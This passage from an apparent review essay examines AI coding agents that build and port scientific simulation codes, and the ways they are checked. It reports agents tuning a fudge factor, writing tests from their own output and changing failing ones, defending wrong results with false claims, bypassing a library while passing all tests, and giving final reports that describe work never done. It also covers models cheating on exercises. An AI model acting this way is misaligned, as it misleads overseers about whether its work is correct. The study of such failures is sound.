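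The written instructions included the rule against fudge factors from the start. Nguyen thinks the agent followed the rule literally, because it regarded α as a free parameter of an existing formula. That reading seems generous, because the rule covered any multiplier tuned to make a test pass, including α. Either way, the rule worked only if the agent recognised its own violation.

### When to call a human

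The changelog entries for those 33 sessions described only new attempts, with no repetition or contradiction to show that the agent was stuck. Nguyen therefore adopted a rule that a human should review the work after about 5–10 sessions without steady improvement in the target error. Nguyen estimates that this would have flagged the problem at around session 30 instead of session 56.

A harness could apply such a rule automatically if the agent records its errors in a table after every session. It should track the worst error, because some curve was nearly always improving during the stall. Nguyen chose the threshold afterwards from a single stall, so other projects may need a different number. But checking a false alarm takes a physicist only a few minutes, whereas this stall took up more than half of the project's sessions. The sessions ran quickly, often in parallel, and judging by the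 log, the whole stall seems to have lasted only about four days.

The alarm also has to reach someone who knows the science well enough to raise specific objections. This agent did not change its approach in response to general doubts, and a supervisor who knew the science only in outline, as in the original CLAX run, might not have been able to say anything more specific.

### A solver without a full reference

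The microwave background has almost exactly the spectrum of a blackbody, an ideal object whose glow depends only on its temperature. An instrument on the COBE satellite confirmed this to within about 50 parts per million. Energy released in the early universe, for example by decaying dark matter, would have left a slight distortion in the spectrum that future instruments might detect. The spectroxide code calculates the distortion that a given release of heat or photons would cause.

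Most research in this field has relied on the program CosmoTherm, but according to Baker and colleagues, no fully open-source code of this kind was available. CosmoTherm's results for single bursts of heat at different times are public. Small distortions add together, so physicists can combine these results to predict the effect of any history of heating. For releases of photons, there were no public tables, only plots in papers and approximate formulas.

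Claude built the initial code on its own over four sessions and about 21 hours of activity, and wrote 101 tests for it. Then, one part at a time, the physicists specified what the code should do, Claude wrote it, and the physicists compared the results with the literature. The program grew to about 14,500 lines of Rust, and the published version has more than 950 tests in Rust and Python. Baker and colleagues estimate that Claude reduced several months of development to weeks.

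Several kinds of oracle took the place of a reference program. The typical difference between the program's spectrum and CosmoTherm's tables was at most 0.1% of the spectrum's peak at the six burst times the physicists plotted. In another test, they started from a perfect blackbody and held the electrons one part in a thousand hotter than the radiation. Theory gives the exact shape of the resulting distortion, and the program matched it to within 0.034% of the peak.

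They also tested with manufactured solutions and found that the errors shrank at the expected rate on finer grids. The evidence is weakest for photon releases, where the physicists found good agreement with CosmoTherm's published plots but could not easily quantify it.

### An error of 10<sup>11</sup> that passed 375 tests

Baker and colleagues describe five physics bugs that passed the whole test suite. The largest concerned bremsstrahlung, in which an electron emits a photon as it passes close to an ion. It is one of two processes that create and destroy photons in the early universe. The other is double Compton scattering, in which a photon strikes an electron and two photons come out. Double Compton scattering dominates at early times and bremsstrahlung later.

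The rate of bremsstrahlung depends on the density of electrons. spectroxide measures time in units of the average interval between a photon's collisions with electrons, which already cancels one factor of the electron density, but Claude's code divided by it again. When distances in the universe were 10,000 times smaller than they are today, a cubic metre held roughly 10<sup>11</sup> electrons, so the extra division made bremsstrahlung about 10<sup>11</sup> times too weak, effectively switching it off.

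All 375 tests in the suite passed. Some depended on bremsstrahlung, but Claude had taken all their expected values from the program's own output, so the faulty program matched them. The heating results did not reveal the error either, because double Compton scattering matters much more there than bremsstrahlung.

When asked about the output, Claude argued that double Compton scattering outweighs bremsstrahlung at all times. That claim is false, but it fitted the faulty numbers. The physicists found the error when they compared spectroxide's results for injected photons with published work.

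Two quick checks would have found the error much earlier: dimensional analysis and a comparison with a single value from an independent calculation. The coefficient should be a pure number, but the extra division gave it units of cubic metres. At a redshift of about 10,000, a standard measure of how strongly the gas absorbs low-frequency photons should be around 1, and a program with bremsstrahlung switched off could not have come close to that value.

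### Tests that repeat the program's mistakes

A self-calibrated test takes its expected value from the code under test, so it works only as a regression test. Baker and colleagues found that Claude wrote such tests unless told otherwise, and tended to change failing tests to fit the code. Claude can write hundreds of tests in minutes, so the number of passing tests soon looks reassuring.

Contributors to spectroxide must now name an independent source for each expected value, such as a formula, a published result or a dimensional argument. Other contributors can check these sources in public before the new code is merged. The physicists also began asking Claude to check the units of every rate coefficient, which it generally did correctly. They report that bugs became noticeably rarer and less severe afterwards, though they give no counts.

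The other four bugs show how many ways there are to pass a test suite with the wrong physics.

| Part of the calculation | Claude's mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of photons | Left out the factor that balances emission and absorption in equilibrium | One measure of the distortion was 0.66 instead of about 1.16 |
| Correction of small numerical energy losses | Put the energy back in an arbitrary spectral shape | A false distortion built up over hundreds of steps |
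| Absorption of injected low-frequency photons | Turned their energy directly into warmer radiation instead of heating the electrons | The distortion had the wrong shape, although the total energy was correct |
| Cooling of electrons as the universe expands | Subtracted 1 from a temperature ratio in the cooling term | The electrons did not cool relative to the radiation |

A fixed-point test should have exposed the missing balance factor. A blackbody in equilibrium should not change, but in the faulty formula its emission and absorption do not cancel. A conservation test could not have exposed the mistake with injected photons, because no energy was missing.

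The two mistakes about energy are almost opposites, and to avoid them a programmer has to know why the energy went missing. If the numerical method lost it, it should be restored as warmer radiation, which leaves the measurable distortion unchanged. That treatment is wrong for energy that photons have really given up, because this energy heats the electrons and so creates a distortion.

The cooling error was the hardest to see in the results. Let ρ be the ratio of electron to radiation temperature, and let Λ be the expansion rate. With no energy release, the correct equation gives roughly ρ = 1/(1 + Λ), slightly below 1. Claude's version gave (1 + Λ)/(1 + Λ), exactly 1. The missing cooling should produce a distortion of about 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, but the tests injected energy at about 10<sup>−5</sup>, thousands of times larger. The physicists had not read the solver line by line and noticed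 the mistake only when they saw the equation in the appendix of their own manuscript.

### Self-justification and false memories

As with the bremsstrahlung result, Claude defended its output when the missing balance factor made the distortion too small, attributing this to an unusually efficient return to equilibrium. Both times, it gave up its explanation only after the physicists insisted on an independent check. Baker and colleagues call this self-justification the most dangerous failure for scientific work because it obstructs debugging. During an unattended run, nobody is there to insist on a check, and the agent may move on to the next task.

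The agent may also write its explanation down. The project's memory file, a kind of progress file, grew to several hundred lines of conventions, known bugs and past decisions. Without it, Claude went back to incorrect assumptions in new sessions. But some early entries recorded tentative conclusions that later proved wrong, so the physicists had to review the file from time to time. An entry that labels a wrong result "expected" could do more harm than the same remark in conversation, because every later session would start from it.

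One precaution would be to record the evidence next to each conclusion. A reader is more likely to question "bremsstrahlung is negligible" if it is followed by "(from our own output)".

### What the reviewing agents caught and missed

The physicists also had other agents review the code, including OpenAI's Codex and copies of Claude with specialised tasks. The most effective method was to tell the reviewers that someone else had written the code and that the aim was a critical rebuttal. Baker and colleagues attribute its success to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what the user seems to want, which in this case was to find flaws. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not compare different prompts on the same code.

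These reviews found real faults, including two integrals for the same energy that used different numerical rules. They also produced false alarms, which a physicist had to sort out.

The agents' clearest failure concerned electron cooling. After Claude corrected the equation, the physicists asked reviewing agents to check that part of the program specifically, and the agents reported no remaining problems. A comparison with CosmoTherm's tables then showed a discrepancy, which the agent that had written the code dismissed as expected. That agent found a second bug, a missing normalisation in the same cooling term, only after one of the physicists examined the electron temperature directly and saw that it was evolving incorrectly.

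Starting with a fresh context kept the reviewers from defending old work, but it did not give them a correct value to compare with. The tables provided one, and the comparison revealed the fault after two sets of agents had accepted the code.

During peer review, one of the journal's referees ran an AI review of the public code and found two defects that the project's own reviews had missed. An example in the instructions did not run, and a Python copy of some of the Rust functions used an oversimplified formula for the number of free electrons at late times. An earlier audit had corrected the formula in Rust, but nobody had made the same correction in Python.

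After fixing both, the developers added tests that compare the two versions at several hundred points. The first run found five more differences. The main solver's results were unaffected, but some limits calculated with the faster approximate method shifted. This simple comparison found more than the AI reviews had, probably because the physicists had paid less attention to the copy than to the main solver.

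### How far the two records can be compared

In CLAX-PT, most wrong code failed a test. The agent could usually locate the error by comparing its output with the reference, but it still stalled for a long time while six tests were failing. Only the factor of 0.27 made a failing test pass while the code was still wrong. In spectroxide, the agent often had no outside value to check its results against, so wrong code passed from the beginning. A group with a reference implementation should therefore watch for stalls and tuned numbers, while a group without one should first check where the expected values come from.

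The two records cannot show which project had the higher error rate, because Nguyen tried to count every event, whereas Baker and colleagues chose five bugs as illustrations. Neither project kept complete session transcripts, so outsiders cannot make their own count of the errors.

Nguyen's count is also inexact. The development log records each fix but not who proposed it, so the attribution relies on Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's review of its own logs. A second pass over the log gave the same attribution in 12 of the 15 cases. The detailed list labels 11 events as the agent's own work, not ten, and one of these is the introduction of the 0.27 factor, which was not really a success. The main text and the appendix also differ on which event was the third to need a physicist. Nguyen considers any total from 13 to 15 defensible, and these discrepancies don't change the overall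 pattern.

The record also has some selection bias. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the project offered few chances to see a physicist's intuition mislead an agent that was making progress.

The projects are not independent of each other either. Mishra-Sharma is an author of spectroxide and wrote the original account of CLAX, and Nguyen also collaborated on CLAX. Both projects come from cosmology and used Claude Code, so their shared findings may partly reflect shared methods.

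*Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026), a record from outside this group, supports the same conclusion. It describes an astrophysics program for simulating gas, magnetic fields and dust, which one researcher built from scratch with coding agents. The program ran efficiently on 32,768 graphics chips of the Frontier supercomputer. Agents produced working code that passed its tests on the first attempt in only a third of the sessions, and 40 sessions needed human intervention. In one case, an agent added a method meant to correct a known numerical problem but left out a pressure term, and the omission cancelled the correction. The code still passed the standard shock-wave tests, and a physicist had to diagnose the fault.

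### Whether better models would need less supervision

Nguyen concludes that the design of the supervision mattered more than the model's capability in making the output trustworthy. One project cannot establish this, because neither the supervision nor the models' general capability varied in a controlled way. Both main failures also happened while the written protocol was in force. The changelog did not reveal the stall, and the rule against fudge factors did not prevent the use of one. The stall ended because a physicist knew how the damping works, and that knowledge is harder to copy into another project than a protocol is.

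Software outside physics can also pass its tests without being right. Carlini's compiler passed nearly all its tests but produced a version of SQLite that took hours to do work that should take seconds. This counts against Nguyen's contrast between physics and the compiler, which assumes that tests capture everything that matters for the compiler.

Newer models may recognise a wrong design more often. CLAX-PT dates from April 2026, and spectroxide began with Claude Opus 4.6 and continued with Opus 4.7. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested nine models on a related skill. Each agent had to measure how a simulated plate conducts and stores heat, using a supplied simulator that sometimes omitted relevant physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the plate. In one example, the simulator's best fit looked nearly perfect, but its conductivity was 12% too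 low.

For each property, the agents gave a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. When physics was missing from the simulator, most models' ranges contained the true value in only 20–62% of cases, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable named the missing physics in 89% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 35%. Astra's ranges often contained the true value even when it did not name the missing physics, because it chose experiments, such as gentle heating, in which the flawed simulator was still accurate.

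More reasoning helped some models, but not older ones. At its highest reasoning settings, Opus 5.5 improved more than tenfold and came close to Astra's usual performance. General advice had little effect, much as in CLAX-PT. Asking models for wider ranges did not help, and explaining a good strategy improved their scores but hardly changed how often their ranges contained the true value.

These results make it plausible that a model from late 2026 would have abandoned the wrong design in CLAX-PT sooner. They do not establish this, because Weston and colleagues studied only heat conduction, in short tasks where the agent wrote no solver. Their agent could also run new experiments that contradicted its simulator, a source of correction that an agent lacks when it writes tests from its own output.

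Even a model that is good at spotting mistakes benefits from an outside reference. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 build simulations from a written guide. They planted one error in each of four copies of the guide, and three of the four errors were resolved before the final stage of development. The original guide also contained silent errors that nobody had planted, which the researchers found by comparing the results with a separate model in COMSOL, a commercial simulation program.

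## Ports of production simulation codes

A port is a new version of an existing program, written in another language or for another kind of computer. Unlike the spectroxide team, a group writing a port has a complete reference implementation from the start. The old program can supply the intermediate values of every routine as well as the final results.

### Why Fortran models are moving

Large Fortran models are hard to move to graphics processors (GPUs), which give many newer supercomputers most of their speed by applying the same operation to thousands of values at once. The main GPU manufacturers, NVIDIA and AMD, each have their own programming system, and both suit C++ better than Fortran.

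One option is to keep the Fortran and add directives, comments that tell the compiler which loops to run on the GPU. The result can work well on one machine but badly on another. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier directive-based port of parts of the ocean model FESOM2 made some routines much faster but was hard to maintain and to get running on other machines. *ORB5X* (Sadr, Lanti and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble with ORB5, a fusion plasma simulation program that depended on the Fortran support in NVIDIA's compiler.

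The alternative is to rewrite the model in C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets programmers write each loop once and choose at build time whether it runs on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs or CPUs. C++ also has mature tools for computing derivatives on GPUs, which was one reason for converting the solid mechanics program in *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization*. Rewriting a model this way has usually taken specialists years.

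### How NICAM moved to C++

NICAM is a global climate model that researchers have developed for more than two decades. Its Fortran version already ran on NVIDIA GPUs using directives. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes how Claude Code, mostly running Claude Fable 5, ported the code to Kokkos so that it could also run on AMD hardware.

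The agent analysed about 140,000 lines of Fortran and wrote 35,000 lines of C++. The C++ version is shorter partly because nested loops are more compact in Kokkos, and partly because the team ported only the options used in its chosen configuration. That configuration includes the dynamical core, which calculates how the air moves, and seven physics packages for processes such as clouds, radiation and turbulence.

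The work began with a short instruction file containing the final goal, an instruction to discuss a plan first, and rules such as leaving files outside the project unchanged. After reading the Fortran, the agent asked the team to settle three design choices. One answer was to start with the dynamical core alone, without clouds or radiation.

The agent then wrote the agreed plan to a progress file, `Porting_Progress.md`. The plan listed milestones in order of dependency, from the build system and the grid to the routine that advances the model in time. Each milestone had a condition for completion. The file also linked each Fortran module to its planned C++ counterpart and recorded the decisions the team had confirmed.

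At each milestone, the agent translated a module, tested it against the Fortran version and reran all the earlier tests. A person then reviewed the test results, the organisation of the code and the order in which routines called one another. The agent recorded its progress and continued only after that person approved the milestone.

Review also caught problems unrelated to wrong answers. For example, the agent tried to reproduce the effect of the Fortran code's directives for Fujitsu processors in the new code, and the team removed these additions. The agent also tended to shorten variable names, which made the two versions harder to compare by eye.

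### Checking single routines and short runs

The first level of checking covered one routine at a time. The team saved a routine's inputs and outputs from a Fortran run, ran the C++ routine on the same inputs and compared the outputs. A result passed if its relative error was at most 10<sup>−13</sup> or its absolute error at most 10<sup>−12</sup>. Rounding a 64-bit number causes a relative error of about 10<sup>−16</sup>, so this tolerance allows for the rounding errors of many operations but leaves very little room for a real mistake. The tolerance can be this strict because each routine runs only once, from identical inputs, so differences have no time to build up.

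At the second level, the whole model ran for 30 or 60 time steps (15 or 30 minutes of simulated time). The team compared its fields and its energy and mass budgets with those of the Fortran model. This comparison exposed a mistake that no routine test could have found.

All the physics packages had passed tests of their individual routines, but a short run of the full model showed a systematic error in the infrared radiation reaching the ground. The surface temperature was wrong because the port lacked the step that reconstructs it at startup. The earlier tests had missed this because they took the temperature from saved Fortran data. Any test that supplies perfect inputs will miss errors in how the model produces those inputs.

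### Why a chaotic model needs ensembles

The short runs could not show whether the port would still behave correctly after several days. The C++ compiler may add numbers in a different order from the Fortran compiler, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, the resulting rounding differences grow. Suppose a difference of 10<sup>−10</sup> degrees doubles every three hours. After two days it is less than 0.00001 degrees, but soon after the fourth day it exceeds one degree.

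From then on, the two programs simulate different weather, even if both are correct. A useful test therefore checks whether the port's results fall within the range that the original program produces. Loosening the tolerance would not be enough, because a correct port can eventually differ from the original as much as two unrelated days in the same season differ from each other.

An ensemble, a set of runs from nearly identical starting points, measures that range. Ren and colleagues adapted a method that developers of another climate model, the Community Earth System Model, use to check new versions. They created 100 starting states by adding random changes of up to 10<sup>−10</sup> degrees to the temperatures, then ran both programs from each state for ten simulated days. For the last five days of every run, they calculated 59 quantities, including global averages and terms in the energy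 and mass budgets.

They expressed each result as a z-score, which measures how far it lies from the average of the Fortran runs:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the value from one run of the port, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the Fortran runs for the same quantity. Suppose the Fortran runs have an average surface temperature of 288.00 K with a standard deviation of 0.05 K. A run of the port that gives 288.08 K has a z-score of 1.6, which means it is 1.6 standard deviations above the average. To get comparable scores for the original code, the team scored each Fortran run against the other 99.

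Each program had 5,900 scores. In both cases, 95.3% of them lay between −2 and 2, close to the 95.4% expected if the values follow a bell curve.

Ren and colleagues plotted the scores for each quantity separately and found that the two programs' distributions overlapped substantially. This is stronger evidence than the overall percentage, which could stay high despite a serious fault in one quantity. If all 100 scores for one of the 59 quantities were far out of range, the total would fall only from 95.3% to about 93.7%.

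The test could still miss some faults, because global averages can hide regional errors that cancel out and ten days is too short to reveal a slow drift in the ocean. The team set no formal threshold for passing and did not report trying the test on a deliberately broken version of the code. Planting a few faults, as in mutation analysis, would show how large an error the ensembles can detect.

### Speed, cost and human review

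On the same NVIDIA GPU, 120 time steps took 81 seconds with the Fortran version and 47.3 seconds with the port, making the port 1.71 times as fast. On an AMD chip, the port took 52.6 seconds, 1.54 times as fast as the Fortran version on the NVIDIA GPU. The port's calculations alone were 1.38 times as fast on the NVIDIA GPU, so part of the gain came from elsewhere. The Fortran version repeatedly copied data into temporary arrays and waited for the copies to finish, and the port avoids much of this. Careful revision of the Fortran might have achieved some of the same improvement.

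The team paid for a subscription. At list prices, the model use, including the later analysis and plotting, would have cost $5,589, or about 16 cents per line of C++. This is close to the cost per line of the compiler, Bun and Copilot projects.

Of the roughly four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processed, 96.5% were context it had already read, because it has to take the whole conversation into account at every step. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for this stored text, but it still made up 55% of the cost. Newly generated text made up 0.4% of the tokens and 11% of the cost. An agent that works in short sessions and keeps its notes in files therefore costs less per step, because it carries less old text.

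Over 23 active days, people sent the agent 797 instructions, about 35 a day, and the agent produced an average of 7.5 messages for each one. Only 355 of the instructions concerned porting. The rest concerned code review, revision and verification. These counts leave out days spent only on review, and nobody recorded working hours.

Ren and colleagues say that progress was limited mainly by human review, because the agent could write code faster than a person could inspect it, and by their subscription's usage limit, which repeatedly interrupted the work. They also think they asked the agent for confirmation more often than necessary, since this was their first port of this size with an agent. This applies to some of their exchanges with the agent, not to the numerical tests. It suggests that a second port could need less attention, and the team is preparing one with a more automated workflow.

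### Translating literally

Other groups have used agents for similar work, with different ways of translating, checking and supervising. The table compares NICAM with five other projects.

| Project | Change | Main check | Human supervision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICAM, atmosphere | Fortran to C++ with Kokkos | Routine tests, short runs and ensembles | Approval at every milestone | 1.71 times as fast on the same GPU |
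| FESOM2, ocean and sea ice | Fortran to C, then to C++ with Kokkos | Five-year statistics, then identical output | Automatic acceptance of edits; experts reviewed plans and changes | GPU nodes 1.6–3.7 times as fast as ordinary nodes on large grids |
| ORB5X, fusion plasma | Fortran to C++ with Kokkos | Comparison of complete output files | A developer reviewed each patch | Very close agreement in three test cases; still slower than the Fortran |
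| GAMESS, quantum chemistry | Fortran 77 to Fortran 2008 | Identical energies in 51 tests | People approved commands and merges | All 12 files pass; not yet in the production version |
| NMAP-RKPM, solid mechanics | Fortran to C++ | Build and tests after each step | A developer chose the steps and reviewed changes | Works on ordinary processors; GPU version still to come |
| Six small routines | Fortran to C++ with Kokkos | Output at several problem sizes | None during a run | Correct first version in 29 of 30 runs with the best model |

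The overriding rule Koldunov's group gave Claude Code for porting FESOM2 was to translate the Fortran line by line and never improve it. Koldunov had tried the port before and failed because small improvements accumulated. In one case, a simple formula had replaced a lookup table and produced values of the wrong size. The output looked plausible each time, and finding the cause could take weeks.

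The rule also makes debugging easier. At one point, the new ocean model was stable with time steps of 500 seconds but failed with the 1,800 seconds used in production. The Fortran was stable at 1,800 seconds, so the fault had to be in the port, not the physics. Each processor in such a model handles one region and keeps copies of values from just across the border. The agent's code had updated two coefficients inside each region but not in these copies. The resulting instability grew with the square of the time step, so it was about 13 times stronger at 1,800 seconds than at 500.

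The similarly strict instructions for ORB5X barred the agents from simplifying formulas or reordering arithmetic, and required them to keep even error checks that looked redundant. Array numbering was a common danger. C++ arrays start at 0, while Fortran arrays usually start at 1 but can start at any integer, so a translation can compile and still read the neighbouring element.

The NMAP-RKPM developers first asked a model to translate the whole program at once. The result often failed to compile or gave wrong answers. They then wrote a detailed "translation contract", translated some routines by hand as examples, and had the agent continue in small steps. They found that cheaper models followed the contract better than more capable ones, which tended to make unrequested changes. They did not test this systematically, and it may not apply to newer models.

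Literal translation can fail when the original code is misleading. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* gives an example from GAMESS, where an old routine packed several integers into storage declared as floating-point numbers. The agent copied the declaration, and the new code compiled but corrupted the packed integers. The agent's own tests ran 10,000 trials without reaching the affected code. The first full chemistry test failed at once, with an initial energy of −61.29 hartrees instead of −37.17.

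An agent then wrote a search program that found the faulty routine among 38 in five rounds. The agent also added a rule to the project's style guide so that later sessions would check for the same mistake, and applying the rule revealed two more instances in the same file. Only six of the project's 55,916 lines were wrong, so a reader who checked a sample of the code would probably have missed them.

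### Exact agreement or similar statistics

The new GAMESS code stayed in Fortran, and all 612 test runs reproduced the original energies exactly. Koldunov and colleagues split the FESOM2 port in two so that they could require exact agreement for at least half of it.

In the first stage, the agent translated 74,000 lines of Fortran into about 20,000 lines of C. The change of compiler ruled out identical results, so the team compared five simulated years. The five-year averages of sea-surface temperature had a root-mean-square difference of 0.006 °C. In the second stage, the agent converted the C to C++ with Kokkos. On ordinary processors, this version had to reproduce the C version's output exactly for a simulated year, and it did. The C stage let the team look for translation errors separately from errors in the parallel code.

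The agent also kept the C version of each routine inside the new program as a "twin". Developers could switch on a check that ran both versions on the same data and reported the largest difference. This tests each routine on values from a real simulation, which a few saved inputs may not represent.

Sea ice movement differed most. After one year, ice velocities in the GPU version had a correlation of only 0.92 with those in the Fortran version, but 0.9998 with those in the C version. The difference therefore arose almost entirely in the first stage, the translation from Fortran to C, where the check was statistical. The cause could be harmless chaos or a small mistake. Koldunov and colleagues compared single runs, so their results do not show how much two Fortran runs would differ. An ensemble like NICAM's could be used to measure that.

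Sadr's group compared complete output files from three plasma simulations and found agreement close to the limit of numerical precision. During the port, the developers accepted a change only if it reduced the number or size of the discrepancies, or left them unchanged and made the next step possible. On its own, this rule would also allow a tuned constant like the factor of 0.27 in CLAX-PT. As further safeguards, a developer reviewed every patch, and the group kept the Fortran alongside the C++ for comparison.

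### What the original program could not reveal

Comparing a port with the original code can reveal an error only if the test runs the relevant code under realistic conditions. In the FESOM2 port, the agent used 10<sup>−9</sup> instead of the Fortran value of 0.1 for a constant that stabilises the time-stepping method. The mistake made the simulation unstable in the central Arctic, but only after about 110 simulated days and only with the production time step.

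Finding the error took several sessions because a comment in the code gave the wrong value and the agent trusted it. The team then required every statement about a constant in the Fortran to include the file, the line and the value found there. The same precaution takes little effort in progress files and lets a later session check a claim in seconds.

A test that compares old and new code can also pass because both have the same fault. For three of the twelve GAMESS files, the agents had built the old and new test programs without a compiler setting that the real program needs. The outputs matched, so the tests passed. The problem was found only when the build settings were standardized across the project. The standard GAMESS tests did not have this weakness because their expected values came from a separate production build.

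A similar problem arose in FESOM2 when the agent created an array before writing the code to fill it. The array contained only zeros, as did the version it was compared with at that stage. Checking that each physical quantity lies in a plausible range can catch this without a reference version.

### Ports with and without people

Only one of these projects ran without human intervention. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which separate agents translate a routine, compile it, run it, test it against the Fortran and try to make it faster. If a step fails, another agent attempts a repair, up to ten times for each kind of failure, before the workflow stops.

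Four models each attempted six routines of 129 to 256 lines five times, for 120 runs. GPT-5 produced a correct first version in 29 of its 30 runs and completed all the rounds of optimisation in 24, for about two dollars or less per routine. The two models with downloadable weights each produced a correct first version in 19 of 30 runs. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

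The tests could accept incorrect versions. For one of the six routines, which uses random numbers, the test accepted any output that was not zero. In a few runs on another routine, the model Qwen3.5 produced versions that passed the test while doing less than the full calculation. Gupta and colleagues noticed because the apparent speed exceeded what the hardware could achieve. They excluded these results and suggest using random inputs to catch such cases automatically. A version that skipped less work might have stayed below the hardware limit and escaped notice.

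If a large model consisted of 100 such routines and each had a 97% chance of success, about three would still need a person's attention. Someone would also have to connect the routines, and the missing surface temperature in NICAM arose at that step. The small routines had no such connections to a larger model.

The large ports had much more supervision. Claude Code could edit FESOM2 without asking for approval, but ocean modellers set its direction, reviewed its plans and changes, and diagnosed subtle errors that the tests had detected. In the GAMESS project, nobody read all of the new code, but people approved commands, judged whether results were acceptable and decided what to merge. That project is the best evidence for replacing line-by-line reading with an exact test, though an operator still had to be present while the agents worked.

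These ports are good evidence that agents can translate large scientific programs when experts direct the work and a trusted original supplies reference results. They provide little evidence about whether agents can work unsupervised for days, because no group repeated a large port with less supervision to see which errors would have remained. Some of the human checks look easy to automate. For instance, a script could have compared the NICAM port's energy budget with the original Fortran model's after every milestone. It is less clear whether an agent would then have traced the discrepancy to the missing start-up step or changed the radiation code until the numbers matched.

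## Controlled experiments on tests, testers and memory files

In a controlled experiment, researchers repeat the same task many times and change one part of the set-up, such as whether the agent can run the tests. If the results differ, that part is the likely cause. The physics codes and ports don't allow this comparison because each group carried out its project only once.

### A library that the tests never used

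*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined how access to tests changes what an agent builds. The Microsoft researchers had agents rebuild an interactive table for web pages in Angular, a framework for building web interfaces. The original, written in a different framework, React, served as the reference implementation.

The agents had to produce a library of components that other programmers could use in their own pages. The instructions ruled out a single large demonstration page. But a component library shows nothing on screen until a page uses it, so the 222 tests ran in a browser against a demo page that the agents had to build first. In a good solution, the demo contains little code of its own. When a user clicks a column heading, for example, the demo calls the library to sort the rows.

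The researchers used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no tests and had to check its own work, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards. In the second, it could run the tests as often as it liked, but the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition omitted this warning. Agents that ran the tests saw each test's name and result but not its code.

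| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Runs that bypassed the library, Claude | Runs that bypassed the library, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Agents without tests built real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. When agents had the tests, every run but one scored 221 or 222. The exception, a GPT run that never used the tests, scored 161, which is typical of the runs without them.

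The demo often did work that belonged in the library, a serious fault that the high scores did not reveal. The researchers checked four of the library's main jobs (sorting, selecting rows, resizing columns and keyboard navigation) in each of the 12 runs with access to tests. This happened in 20 of these 48 cases. In eight of the 20, the library had no working code for the job. In the other 12, the library had working code, but the demo never called it. One GPT run produced no library at all, only a single file of 1,758 lines, although the agent's final message described a set of standalone components.

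To confirm that the code in those 12 cases was unused, the researchers replaced it with code that did nothing and reran the tests. The results did not change. In one GPT run, for example, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. As a control, the researchers made the same change in a Claude run whose demo did use the library, and 12 of the 29 tests failed. Both runs had perfect scores before this check.

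Removing the supplied tests would not solve the problem. Agents without them wrote their own, but these covered small pieces of code, and none of these tests ran the table in a browser, where most of the missing behaviour would have shown up. One agent considered a browser test and decided it was unnecessary. Agents with access to the supplied tests wrote none of their own.

### How far a warning helps

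Claude never bypassed the library when it had the warning, and did so in two of three runs without it. This is weak evidence that the warning worked. Even if the instructions made no difference, both runs with a bypass would fall in the group without the warning one time in five. Ma and colleagues also changed other parts of the instructions. For instance, the version without the warning told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered the task's requirements.

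GPT used the tests in two of the runs with the warning and bypassed the library both times. This also went against the instruction, given in all 18 runs, to build reusable parts instead of one large demo.

A larger experiment on warnings also gave mixed results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and said cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under a warning. A warning is therefore worth including, but a scientist can't assume it works for a particular model.

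### Whether bypassing the library is test gaming

Ma and colleagues argue that their agents were not reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. A correct library would have passed every test, the agents could not read the tests' code, and the instructions did not make passing the tests the goal. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) covers the more familiar kind of cheating, in which an agent writes the expected answers into its program or edits the test files. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the sorting worked, and a visitor to the demo page would have noticed nothing wrong.

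This still counts as test gaming in the broader sense, because the tests were meant to show that the library worked and the agents passed them with code outside it. As oracles, the tests were complete, because they accepted every correct library, but not sound, because they also accepted a project with no library.

It is less clear whether the agents were aware of what they were doing. One GPT run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But several final messages described a finished library that did not exist, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have realized this.

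The answer affects the remedy less than one might expect. Hidden tests are a common defence against programs that contain the expected answers, but these tests were already hidden. Gabor and colleagues found that extra hidden tests barely improved the detection of cheating, while a language model that judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases. The most direct check for a bypassed library is to disable the code that is supposed to do the work and see whether the program still passes.

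These results come from a single web component, so applying them to numerical code is an inference. Tests of a numerical library usually call its functions directly, which leaves less room to put the work elsewhere. The risk is greater when the tests run a whole program through an example script, because the script could contain the physics. Numerical code can also fit its tests too closely in other ways, as CLAX-PT did with the factor of 0.27.

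Scientists can easily use the disabling check on their own code. In a cosmology solver, for example, they could make the recombination routine return a constant and rerun the tests. If the tests still pass, either the program does not use that routine or the tests do not depend on it.

### Writing code and writing tests are different skills

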